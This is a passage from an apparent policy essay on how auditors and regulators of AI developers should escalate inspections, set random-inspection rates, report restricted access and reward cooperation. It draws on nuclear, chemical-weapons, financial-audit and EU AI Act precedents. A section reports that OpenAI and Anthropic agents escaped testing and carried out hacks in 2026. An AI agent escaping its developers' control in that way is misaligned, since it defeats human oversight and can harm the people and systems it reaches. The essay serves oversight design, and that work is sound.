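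The court extended this reasoning to workplaces in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). An Idaho plumbing and electrical firm had turned away a safety inspector who admitted that nobody had complained about it. The court required a warrant, but held that the government could get one either with specific evidence about the firm or by showing that it had selected the firm under a general plan based on neutral sources. An AI audit agreement could similarly let the auditor visit a data centre either because the logs gave reason to inspect it or because it was chosen at random.

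The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection if the information a state has provided, including its explanations, isn't adequate for the agency to do its job. It did so in 1993, when it asked to see two sites in North Korea. This is a good model for AI auditors because it is easier to show that the evidence doesn't answer a question than that a developer has probably broken a rule, and it doesn't accuse anyone. But an auditor can always claim to need more, so the auditor should have to name the question, explain why the existing evidence doesn't answer it, and say what the next step would add.

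The two votes in the table show how much the default matters. An inspection would go ahead if the chemical weapons council split evenly over the request, but not if the nuclear test council did. Inspections are easiest to block under the draft superintelligence treaty. Its council begins with the United States and China as members and acts by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification efforts, with full access to the treaty body's information. They also propose that a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and that no country face more than 20 such inspections a year.

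A private auditor has no council, but the audit agreement could provide that a specific request takes effect after two days unless an independent lawyer, chosen beforehand by both sides, finds it abusive or unrelated to the audit.

### How the European Union escalates

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act form a rough sequence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, normally starts by requesting documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. Any request for access to the model must state its purpose, reasons and deadline, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce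 a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The implementing regulation, in force since August, could allow a more intrusive second step than the access the embedded assessors of 2026 had. The Commission can request source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that employees have. It can also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for a developer to recognise an official test and adapt to it, as Volkswagen did. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), although the regulation sets out no procedure for this.

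Interim measures are outside this sequence. The Commission can order them before it opens proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence appears to show one before a full investigation. A fine takes much longer, because the developer can see the evidence against it and gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

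An emergency order can reasonably require less proof than a fine because the Commission can lift the order if it turns out to be wrong. The urgency condition matters just as much. If a developer skipped a test for a model it has since deleted, it may have clearly broken a rule, but an emergency order would have nothing to stop.

### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their escaped agents in July, before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel answers. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, and an official said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

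The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The New Indian Express reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the office had sent more than 30 requests by early October, on subjects from copyright to safety.

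Both companies had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies. French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* states that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November.

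On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

The early briefings are weak evidence of compliance, because both companies were about to publish the news anyway. The office considered the documents insufficient, which was a reason to move from voluntary to compulsory requests but not evidence of concealment, because the companies had chosen what to send before they knew what the office would ask.

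Opening formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, but it would not in itself make the inspection more intrusive. The AI Office can evaluate a model without opening proceedings, and could open them based on documents alone. Anyone following the case could therefore learn much more from a request for access to the models or internal systems than from the announcement of proceedings.

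The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Constantin reported that some lawyers argue its research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. While this remains unsettled, refusing further access on legal grounds would be fairly weak evidence of a violation, because a compliant company might also want a court to decide.

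### A graded scale from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides in advance how much extra inspection each kind of problem will bring. Since 2000 it has rated inspection findings and plants' performance figures by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red are increasingly serious. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at an increase of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000. The Commission then uses an "action matrix" to set its response based on the colours. The table gives a simplified version of the one in use in the early 2020s.

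| Results at the plant | Response |
|---|---|
| All green | The baseline inspections that every plant gets |
| One or two white | An extra inspection to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
| One yellow, or three white in the same area of safety | A broader inspection, in which the regulator checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| One red, several yellow, or a serious problem that persists | A diagnostic inspection across the plant |
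| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

Operators know what consequences a finding will have, and an inspector who gets on well with the plant manager can't easily waive the next step. Cooperation isn't one of the inputs to the table, so it can't improve a plant's position there. The regulator deals with obstruction and false statements separately, through its ordinary enforcement process. Even the best plants still receive baseline inspections, and Charnock and colleagues note that each plant has at least two resident inspectors.

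An AI regulator could draw up a similar table. An untested model might count as white if eight people used it and yellow if the whole company did. A second such case within a year might count as red. The regulator would have to set these levels by judgement, because nobody can calculate how much skipping a biological-weapons test raises the chance of an attack, whereas engineers can calculate the risk of core damage.

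A matrix like this also applies only to what inspectors have found. The commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of 2001 so that inspectors could look for cracks in the lid of its reactor. The operator argued, in documents and briefings, that the plant could safely wait. The commission accepted that account in place of an inspection and agreed to a delay until February. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. In 2006, the operator admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the commission to win the delay, and paid $28 million.

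### Acting on ambiguous findings

Much of what an AI auditor finds will be hard to grade. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses for treaty inspectors whose evidence is inconclusive. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If that didn't settle the matter, they would investigate the suspicious site, team or activity, using their usual methods more intensively. They could, for example, interview more of its staff or check a larger share of its computing jobs. Because such an investigation is a burden, the prospect of one also encourages developers to keep their records in order.

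The next step is to use methods that the rules would not normally allow. A compliance test that usually gives only a yes or no might reveal more detail. The developer's relevant employees could examine material that only automated programs had checked, and outside inspectors might eventually read the code themselves. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters as a precaution while they investigate. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a developer from building up a serious violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

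In the earlier example of the unlisted coding model, a focused investigation would mean pulling the access records of every internal model from January to June. Reading the testing software's code would be more intrusive, and would make sense only if the developer claimed that the test ran automatically and left no record.

The ladder works best for cases of honest confusion. If a question could expose a witness, such as the engineer who mentioned the coding model, the auditor should start at the second step. A pause is meant to prevent harm in the meantime and reveals nothing about what already happened, so it doesn't really belong at the top of a ladder of inspection steps. An inspector who thinks a dangerous model is running now should ask for a pause at once, as the EU's interim measures allow. An inspector looking into a late test from last June may never need one.

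### Comparing the cost of a step with the harm it could avert

A more intrusive step is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. It brings a benefit only if there is a violation and the step reveals it, so the condition is

*probability of violation × detection power × harm averted > cost of the step.*

Dividing both sides gives the threshold at which to escalate:

*probability of violation > cost ÷ (detection power × harm averted).*

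The cost of a more intrusive step should be the total for everyone involved, including the auditor's fees, the engineers' time, any interruption to the developer's work and the risk of a leak. The harm averted is an average over violations, most of which would never hurt anybody. An average of $100 million could represent a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster, about the size of incident that the three American state laws are meant to prevent.

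Suppose finding a violation would avert $100 million of harm. If unannounced access to a wider set of logs costs $2 million and has a detection power of 0.5, its threshold is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4 per cent. If a full inspection of data centres and contractors costs $10 million and has a detection power of 0.8, its threshold is 12.5 per cent. The table gives each step's expected benefit minus its cost for four estimates from the earlier example.

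| What has happened so far | Estimate | $2 million step (threshold 4%) | $10 million step (threshold 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer allowed a log search, which found nothing | 2.3% | No: −$0.9 million | No: −$8.2 million |
| Developer supplied the listed documents | 9.7% | Yes: +$2.9 million | No: −$2.2 million |
| Developer refused log access, as 40% of compliers would | 13% | Yes: +$4.6 million | Just: +$0.6 million |
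| Developer refused log access without explanation | 38% | Yes: +$17.0 million | Yes: +$20.3 million |

A developer that delivers the documents promptly is still subject to the less burdensome step. An unexplained refusal justifies even the more burdensome step, if the auditor has the power to require it.

The rule compares each step only with doing nothing. At 13 per cent, both steps satisfy it, but the cheaper one is the better choice because its expected net benefit is much larger. Going straight to the expensive step is better than stopping after the cheap one only above about 27 per cent. Even at 38 per cent, taking the steps in order may be best. If neither step gives false alarms and the second would catch 80 per cent of the violations the first missed, an auditor who starts with the logs and goes on only if they are clean gains about $24 million on average, compared with $20 million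 for going straight to the data centres. This advantage disappears if the first step gives a violator time to clean up before the second.

#### How much the answer depends on the inputs

At 13 per cent, a small error in the assumed detection power could reverse the decision to carry out a full inspection. If the power were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the threshold would be 13.3 per cent, slightly above the unrounded estimate of 13.25. Nobody knows the power of such an inspection that precisely. It would take a larger error to change the decision about the less intrusive step.

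| Change to the $2 million step | New threshold | Estimates that still justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 9.7%, 13%, 38% |
| Detection power is 0.2, because violators who consent have cleaned their logs | 10% | 13%, 38% |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking secrets worth $5 billion | 14% | 38% |
| Harm averted is $10 million | 40% | None |
| Harm averted is $1 billion | 0.4% | All four |

The third row shows why managed access is worth the effort. A developer that worries about leaks has a legitimate objection to the step as first proposed. Protecting its secrets lowers the threshold back towards 4 per cent, provided that the protections don't weaken the search.

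The estimate of harm averted affects the decision most, and auditors know least about it. Someone who wants to inspect can always imagine a worse disaster, and with a large enough estimate the rule would justify any search of anyone. The auditor, or preferably the regulator, should therefore set the estimate before the audit starts, when nobody knows which decision it will support. It should count only the harm that finding this violation now would prevent. If the untested model has since passed its test, finding the violation late prevents very little harm except by deterring the next one.

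For catastrophic risks, a threshold below 1 per cent would mean almost constant inspection. Charnock and colleagues also argue for constant inspection, but for a different reason. They think developers' systems change so quickly that evaluators should stay permanently, with occasional reviews only as a stopgap.

The estimates are as uncertain as the thresholds. The estimate of 2.3 per cent in the first row of the decision table becomes 4.5 per cent if the search catches only 20 per cent of the violators who consent, which is just enough to justify the $2 million step. But false alarms raise the threshold. If 5 per cent of compliant developers would wrongly come under suspicion, at a cost of $20 million each, the threshold for the cheaper step rises from 4 to about 6 per cent.

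All these thresholds are below 50 per cent, most of them far below, so an auditor should often take a further step while thinking that the developer has probably complied. If the probability of a violation is 38 per cent, waiting until a violation is more likely than not would mean giving up an inspection worth $20 million on average. The standard for *finding* a violation should be far higher, and the auditor should say so in the request so that nobody reads it as an accusation.

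### Why cooperative developers still need inspecting

Applied on its own, the rule would end the inspection of any developer that opened its logs and showed no sign of a violation. Developers would soon learn this, and a violator could clean its logs, invite the auditor in and then commit violations without further inspection, knowing that its estimate was below every threshold. To prevent this, every developer needs to face some chance of an intrusive inspection, however cooperative it has been.

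The smallest chance that deters cheating depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the gain from the violation, *F* the penalty if the auditor catches it, *q* the detection power of the inspection and *r* the chance that the inspection happens. The developer gets caught with probability *rq*. It then loses the gain and pays the penalty, and otherwise it keeps the gain. Its expected profit from cheating is therefore

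*(1 − rq)G − rqF.*

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, if

*r > G ÷ (q(G + F)).*

With a gain of $10 million, a penalty of $90 million and a detection power of 0.5, the minimum inspection rate is 10 ÷ (0.5 × (10 + 90)), or 20 per cent. This rate applies to each opportunity to cheat, so if a developer could hide a violation in any of 30 facilities, inspectors would need to check at least six, chosen at random.

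If the detection power in this example fell below 10 per cent, the formula would give an inspection rate above 100 per cent, and no amount of inspection would deter a violator. A small penalty has the same effect. If the only penalty were Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, a developer with $10 million to gain would profit from cheating even if an auditor with a detection power of 50 per cent inspected it every time. Under the AI Act, a developer with yearly sales of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million, which would lower the minimum inspection rate to about 6 per cent. These are maximum fines, and a developer will discount them if it expects a lenient regulator or a successful appeal. Damage to its reputation would add to the penalty under either law.

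This doesn't contradict the cost-based rule, which covers only what an inspection might find at one developer. Random inspections also change what developers do beforehand, so they can be worthwhile even at a developer with an estimate of 2.3 per cent, where the chance of finding anything is small.

In the Gujarat experiment, doubling the inspection rate at random hardly improved compliance, which is a reason not to expect too much from random inspections. The formula would predict this result if the typical citation cost a plant very little. Random inspections also can't deter a violation that managers don't know about, although they may reveal it.

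Developers must not be able to influence or predict the random draw. The auditor could give a third party the selection method and a sealed random number before the audit, and publish both afterwards to show that the selection was neither a punishment nor a favour.

### Combining the triggers

Random selection is one of four ways to decide when to inspect. The table is partly based on Charnock and colleagues' comparison of timings.

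| Trigger | Main strength | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Auditor can compare results over time and check earlier repairs | Developer can prepare | A yearly check of all models against their test records |
| Random | Shows ordinary conditions and deters cheating everywhere | Vetting, escorts and access are hard to arrange at short notice | Six of 30 facilities, drawn by lot |
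| Event-based | Directs effort to times when the risk has changed | Auditor may depend on the developer to report the event | A test environment fails, or AI agents get new permissions |
| Suspicion-based | Most likely to find a violation on any one visit | Misses whatever nobody suspects | A witness mentions an unlisted model, or the developer refuses access without explanation |

Charnock and colleagues also discuss reviews that happen only when the developer wants them. These are useful for trying out new methods, but developers may be keener to commission them when they expect good results. Such reviews are therefore a poor trigger for a compliance audit and should not count towards the random minimum.

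Targeted inspections should probably take up most of the effort, because in Gujarat they were estimated to reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But AI auditors have less information than Gujarat's regulator had, so they should start with a larger share of random inspections. Once they have evidence that their suspicions are accurate, they should reduce that share, though not below the minimum needed for deterrence.

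Event-based triggers need the most careful drafting. A trigger such as "a significant change in risk" leaves the developer to decide whether it has been met, whereas an auditor can later check "any model that more than 20 employees can use" against access records. Auditors can rely less on the developer by also using events that outsiders can see, such as the release of a new model. An audit agreement could also require developers to send the auditor a copy of any incident report they file under the American state laws.

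### Stopping and stepping down

Inspection rules should set when an inspection ends as well as what starts it. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, inspections would proceed in stages. Inspectors would send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and could continue unless a majority voted to stop them. They would need a separate majority vote to drill for underground evidence. An AI audit could similarly require a new decision for each more intrusive method, so that inspectors allowed to read the logs would need further approval to examine anything else.

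For reviews without a fixed end date, Charnock and colleagues suggest setting completion criteria in advance, such as finishing a list of tests or reaching an agreed level of confidence on each question. They pair this with a maximum length, because a review can otherwise continue long after it has stopped being useful. An auditor could reasonably stop when three conditions hold:

- The evidence answers the compliance question for everything the audit was meant to cover, including related facilities.
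- No remaining step passes the cost-based test, judged by its power to catch violations that the earlier steps would have missed.
- Someone other than the developer has confirmed that it fixed any violation the audit found.

In the coding-model example, the access records showed only eight early users, which lowered the estimate to 16 per cent. That is still above both thresholds, so the auditor shouldn't stop there. A $2 million search for other unlisted models, with a detection power of 0.8 and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would lower the estimate to about 3.8 per cent if it found nothing. A second search of that kind would catch few of the violations the first had missed, so the auditor could then stop if no other step offered more.

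If the auditor stops only because the money or the contract has run out, they should report the question as unresolved. They should not finish early because the developer's staff are friendly, or carry on because the staff are irritated after six weeks of inspection.

After an auditor scales back an intrusive inspection, routine and random inspections should continue. A nuclear plant returns to lighter oversight under the action matrix only after the regulator has inspected the repair, and it still receives the baseline inspections. An AI developer should likewise have to show that a new procedure has worked for several models in a row before the auditor stops checking every launch.

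The auditor should also write down what would reopen the matter. Under its regulation, the European Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the risk from the model changes significantly. The first ground can apply even if no one lied. Anthropic, for example, missed its fourth testing incident when it first searched its own records.

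## Reporting cooperation and deciding what it earns

Many people will read only the summary of an audit report. If the auditor writes there that the developer cooperated fully and that the inspection found no violation, these readers will probably take this as two separate reassurances. But both may be true because the auditor asked for little.

Charnock and colleagues warn that if the public learns only that an outside assessment took place, people may mistake the developer's participation for evidence that its practices were adequate. They discuss the option of an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but it would also let them hide bad results.

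Suppose 100 developers agree to reviews on these terms, and 10 of the reviews find a violation. If developers block eight of those 10 reports, and nine of the 90 clean ones to protect trade secrets, the public will see 17 reviews announced without published findings. Eight of those 17 reviews (47 per cent) found a violation, so an announcement without published findings would be a reason for suspicion.

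### Recording access and findings separately

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good rule for reporting cooperation. The report on a challenge inspection must give the inspectors' factual findings and assess "the degree and nature of access and cooperation" and how far this allowed the team to do its job. The last part matters most, because a host can be polite and punctual yet withhold the one file that would settle the question, or can quarrel and eventually hand over everything.

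The inspected state sees a draft within 20 days and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the treaty's secretariat decides which changes to make. The treaty's executive council then reads the inspectors' report and considers whether a violation occurred, so the inspectors don't make the final decision on compliance.

An AI auditor can follow the same rule by making four entries for each audit question. The table shows how these entries might look for a later check of the biological-weapons promise, covering July to December.

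| Question | Requested | Granted | Found | Could not be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did each listed model pass its test before wide use? | Test reports and logs for 14 models | All, within six days | All 14 passed first | Whether anyone edited the logs before the auditor copied them |
| Is the list complete? | Access records for every internal model | Headquarters only; an affiliate's directors refused | No unlisted model in wide use at headquarters | Use by the affiliate's 40 researchers |
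| Do contractors' results match the developer's copies? | Original results from three contractors | All | All match | Models that the contractors never received |

The "granted" column should contain only facts, such as dates, reasons for refusal and any alternatives offered, because a word like "constructive" doesn't help the reader judge how much the auditor saw. The last column should include gaps that are the auditor's fault, such as logs that nobody had time to read. The table is short enough to publish in full. Charnock and colleagues note that a summary report could leave out relevant context, for instance if someone presses the evaluators to drop a near miss because it caused no harm.

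Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. In this example, the finding about the list could lapse if the developer changed the system that gives staff access to models, because the auditor had tested only the old one.

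### When missing evidence changes the opinion

Financial auditors have a standard way to report a scope limitation, which is a restriction that stops them from getting evidence they need. Under *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the auditor first asks management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that works, there is no scope limitation to report.

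If the auditor still cannot get the evidence, they consider how much of the accounts its absence could affect. When the possible effects are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects of" the matter. When the effects could be material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws or gives a disclaimer of opinion, stating that they could not reach one. Pervasive effects include those that extend across the accounts or involve a substantial proportion of them.

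Records missing from one small affiliate would normally justify a qualified opinion on the biological-weapons promise. But if the developer withheld the access records for headquarters, the auditor could not tell whether the list of models was complete. Every conclusion about "all new models" depends on that list, so the auditor should disclaim an opinion.

The choice between the two depends on what is missing, so an auditor can reach the same opinion whether a fire destroyed the records or a manager locked them away. But a restriction imposed by management may also change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. If an unexplained refusal at the affiliate made the auditor doubt the logs from headquarters, the problem would extend beyond the affiliate and a qualified opinion would be too lenient.

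Here are two short model conclusions, in both of which the auditor found no violation. The first is for an audit with full access:

> In the auditor's opinion, between 1 July and 31 December the developer kept its promise to test each new model for biological-weapons risks before more than 20 employees used it. The auditor found no violation and received all the records, interviews and system access it requested from headquarters, the affiliate and three contractors. In a trial, the auditor's search found 18 of 20 planted violations, but it could not detect use on machines that kept no logs. This opinion does not cover the developer's other commitments.

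The second is for the audit in the table, where access was restricted:

> In the auditor's opinion, except for the possible effects of the affiliate's missing access records, from 1 July to 31 December the developer kept its promise to test each new model for biological-weapons risks before more than 20 employees used it. The affiliate's directors refused to release the records, citing local privacy law, and the developer could offer no other way to count the users, so the auditor does not know whether the affiliate's 40 researchers used an untested model. The auditor found no violation in the available evidence, and the refusal does not establish one.

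If the missing records had covered headquarters too, the second conclusion would instead begin "The auditor does not express an opinion on whether the developer kept its promise". Full access doesn't guarantee the first conclusion, because the auditor may still lack enough evidence for an opinion if the developer's systems keep few logs.

ISA 705 bars auditors from introducing a qualification with "subject to", because the phrase isn't clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't, in the same report, give a clean opinion on one part of them or discuss key audit matters, since either could make the accounts look more credible than they are. An AI auditor who disclaims an opinion should likewise not surround the disclaimer with praise for the developer's openness. AI audits differ in that one developer may make several unrelated promises,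 so an auditor could reasonably give a clean opinion on incident reporting and disclaim one on biological testing, provided the report gives no overall verdict.

Withdrawing from an AI audit is riskier than the standard might suggest, because if the auditor leaves quietly, the developer can hire another and the public may never learn why the first one left. The audit contract should therefore allow a departing auditor to publish the reason. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to state whether the developer substantially complied, but doesn't specify what to write if the auditor can't tell. A disclaimer with reasons seems the honest answer, although nobody has yet tested whether it would satisfy the Act.

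### A smaller penalty

Developers will reasonably ask what they get for opening their files. It could be a smaller penalty, a lighter inspection schedule or a better compliance finding, and auditors and regulators need to decide each separately. Suppose a developer discovers that 60 employees used a model before it was tested, and reports this before anyone else knows. A regulator might reduce the fine and later inspect less often, but the finding must still be that the developer broke its promise to test the model first.

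American prosecutors openly offer smaller penalties to companies that cooperate. Since March 2026, a single policy has covered all federal corporate crime except antitrust. Under its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, the Department of Justice will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can get 50 to 75 per cent off the bottom of the fine range, and others can get at most 50 per cent, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

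Full cooperation is a demanding standard. DOJ's previous policy, the *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, defined it much as the new one does. A company had to disclose relevant facts without being asked, identify everyone involved and point prosecutors to evidence held by others. If it argued that foreign privacy law prevented disclosure, it had to prove this and suggest a lawful alternative. It did not have to give up legal privilege. Each company started with no credit and earned it through specific acts. Volkswagen's meetings and data in 2014 and 2015 would presumably have earned very little under this standard, because the company was hiding its test-recognition software.

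The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes a similar approach. In a case that the SEC (2001) used to explain its policy, a subsidiary's former controller had falsified the books and covered it up. The parent company investigated within a week, dismissed her and two others, disclosed the problem and gave the SEC its interview notes. The SEC took action against the controller but not the company. It listed 13 groups of questions for later cases, including whether anyone had limited the scope of the company's internal review and whether the company had volunteered information that investigators might otherwise have missed. It also warned that a company could meet every criterion and still face enforcement.

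Under the SEC's current enforcement manual, companies typically have to do more than comply with subpoenas to earn credit, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *SEC Division of Enforcement Announces Significant Updates to Enforcement Manual*. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, says companies will rarely get credit for reporting themselves once the media or another regulator has taken an interest. An AI regulator could use the same two limits, giving a developer no credit for sending documents that the law already required or for reporting an incident that was about to appear in the newspapers.

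The EU's AI Act is less explicit about cooperation by developers of general-purpose models. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, along with any commitments the developer made during proceedings or in a code of practice, but it doesn't list cooperation. Article 99, which covers most other penalties under the Act, lists both cooperation and whether the company reported the infringement itself. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing access or giving misleading information as for breaking the substantive rules. A developer's commitments are an odd reason to reduce a fine unless the Commission checks that the developer kept them.

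Penalty discounts can weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, with a gain of $10 million, a penalty of $90 million and a detection power of 0.5, inspectors needed to visit at least 20 per cent of the time to make cheating unprofitable. If any developer could halve the penalty by cooperating *after* being caught, that minimum would rise to about 36 per cent.

Leniency for developers that report a violation *before* anyone detects it need not have this effect. Suppose inspectors visit 25 per cent of the time. A developer that hides its violation loses $2.5 million on average. If it instead reports the violation, gives up the $10 million gain and pays no fine, it breaks even. Reporting is then the better choice, but the developer still gains nothing by breaking the rule. This works only if the regulator can estimate the gain. The gain from skipping a test may be a few weeks' lead over competitors,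 which is hard to value in dollars, so a regulator may want to keep a modest fine even for developers that report.

### A lighter inspection schedule

The best-known argument for treating some companies more gently comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if a company keeps breaking the rules, moving up a pyramid of warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. Regulators should move back down once the company complies. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can punish severely.

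In the game theory behind this proposal, a company "cooperates" by obeying the law, whereas in an AI audit it cooperates just by granting access. A regulator who rewards access as if it were obedience could stay at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid while a company that grants access keeps breaking the law. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a friendly regulator might become too close to industry. They suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in negotiations and the right to bring their own cases. Publishing detailed audit reports would give outsiders some of the same ability to check on AI auditors.

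The International Atomic Energy Agency considers cooperation when it plans inspections. In 2014, it described to its board six "state-specific factors" that help determine how it inspects each country, including the country's nuclear facilities, the type of safeguards agreement it has, the agency's past experience there and the nature and scope of the country's cooperation. This is sensible up to a point, because inspectors may learn as much from fewer visits if a country sends accurate reports on time and answers questions quickly.

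Russia had been objecting to the agency's approach since about 2012. Its diplomats argued that this kind of planning would let inspectors judge countries subjectively, and that politics and other governments' intelligence could influence the results. The agency replied that it would use only objective factors, apply the same process to every country and claim no new powers.

The objection has some force when applied to cooperation. A government that insists on its legal rights can seem uncooperative even if it has nothing to hide, and so can an AI developer that sends every request to its lawyers. An AI regulator can reduce this problem by scoring only what it can count, such as days late, requests refused and errors in past declarations. It should also let the developer see and correct its score. But it shouldn't abandon the factor entirely, because the quality of a developer's records affects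 how much inspection it needs.

Nuclear inspectors also base lighter schedules on favourable findings, which are a better reason than good relations. If a country has accepted the Additional Protocol and the agency concludes that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, the agency can reduce routine inspections. In Japan, from 2004, it replaced some of them with random inspections at short notice, so Japan received fewer visits but could not predict when inspectors would come. An AI developer could similarly have fewer scheduled inspections after several verified launches, while still facing the minimum rate of random ones.

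### Why cooperation should not improve the finding

Cooperation with an audit usually comes after the conduct that the finding describes. For example, a developer that skipped a test in July can't undo that by helping the auditors in January.

Consent to a revealing search is some evidence of compliance, as concluded earlier, and the auditor can use it when deciding whether to inspect further, since a mistake there leads at most to an unnecessary inspection or a missed one. A published opinion needs more support because customers and officials may rely on it for a year, so it should rest on what the auditor examined. Readers who want to give extra weight to the developer's consent can find it in the "granted" column.

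A compliant developer also benefits from granting access even if the auditor gives no bonus for cooperation. Suppose the estimated probability of a violation is 10 per cent, and a search with a 5 per cent false alarm rate finds nothing. If the developer's restrictions reduce the search's detection power to 20 per cent, the estimate falls only to 8.6 per cent. If full access raises the power to 90 per cent, the estimate falls to 1.2 per cent, which gives much stronger support for a clean opinion. Adding a bonus for openness would largely count the same advantage twice.

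Giving auditors access can also lead to a worse finding for the developer. A violator that opens its logs may provide the evidence against itself, and the auditor should report that evidence as plainly as if an informant had supplied it. If the developer deserves leniency for coming forward, the regulator can reduce the penalty.

### Rewards that are hard to exploit

The argument for rewarding cooperation is that auditors will see less if it goes unrewarded. A developer that gets the same treatment whether it volunteers evidence or waits for an order has little reason to volunteer any. DOJ's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* argues that such incentives help officials pursue the people responsible quickly without overburdening businesses. The SEC made a similar point about saving public and shareholder money. The argument is even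 stronger for voluntary AI assessments, where nobody can order the developer to give access to anything.

One objection to rewarding cooperation is that violators will supply whatever the regulator rewards, including courteous meetings and prompt paperwork. The EPA's experience suggests that violators can exploit even a requirement to confess, because companies mostly confessed to missing paperwork.

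Both arguments are right, and a regulator can largely satisfy both by rewarding evidence that it can check and would not otherwise have had. The table applies this test to five possible rewards.

| Reward | How a violator could exploit it | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller fine for answering compulsory requests | Send exactly what the request names | Give no credit for meeting a legal duty |
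| No fine for reporting an unknown violation | Confess to a small one and hide a larger one | Search for related violations first, and limit the leniency to what the developer disclosed |
| Fewer routine visits for continuous log access | Leave some machines out of the logs | Compare the logs with billing records, and keep random visits |
| Public credit for joining an audit scheme | Join, then restrict the scope | Publish the scope and findings instead |
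| Better compliance finding for openness | Stage openness where there is nothing to find | Don't offer it |

The second and third rewards, as redesigned, should satisfy both sides. An honest developer gains by looking for its own mistakes and making its records easier to check. A violator can claim the same benefits only by giving the auditor evidence that could expose it, or by risking that a random visit will reveal what it left out. Some violators will take that risk, especially if they have moved the work somewhere the auditor doesn't know about.

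A regulator that reduces a fine on the day of the confession can't yet know whether the confession was complete, so it could hold back part of the reduction for a year and cancel it if an inspection reveals that the developer concealed something. A developer that made an honest mistake in its confession should keep the reduction, or others will be afraid to report a violation before they fully understand it.

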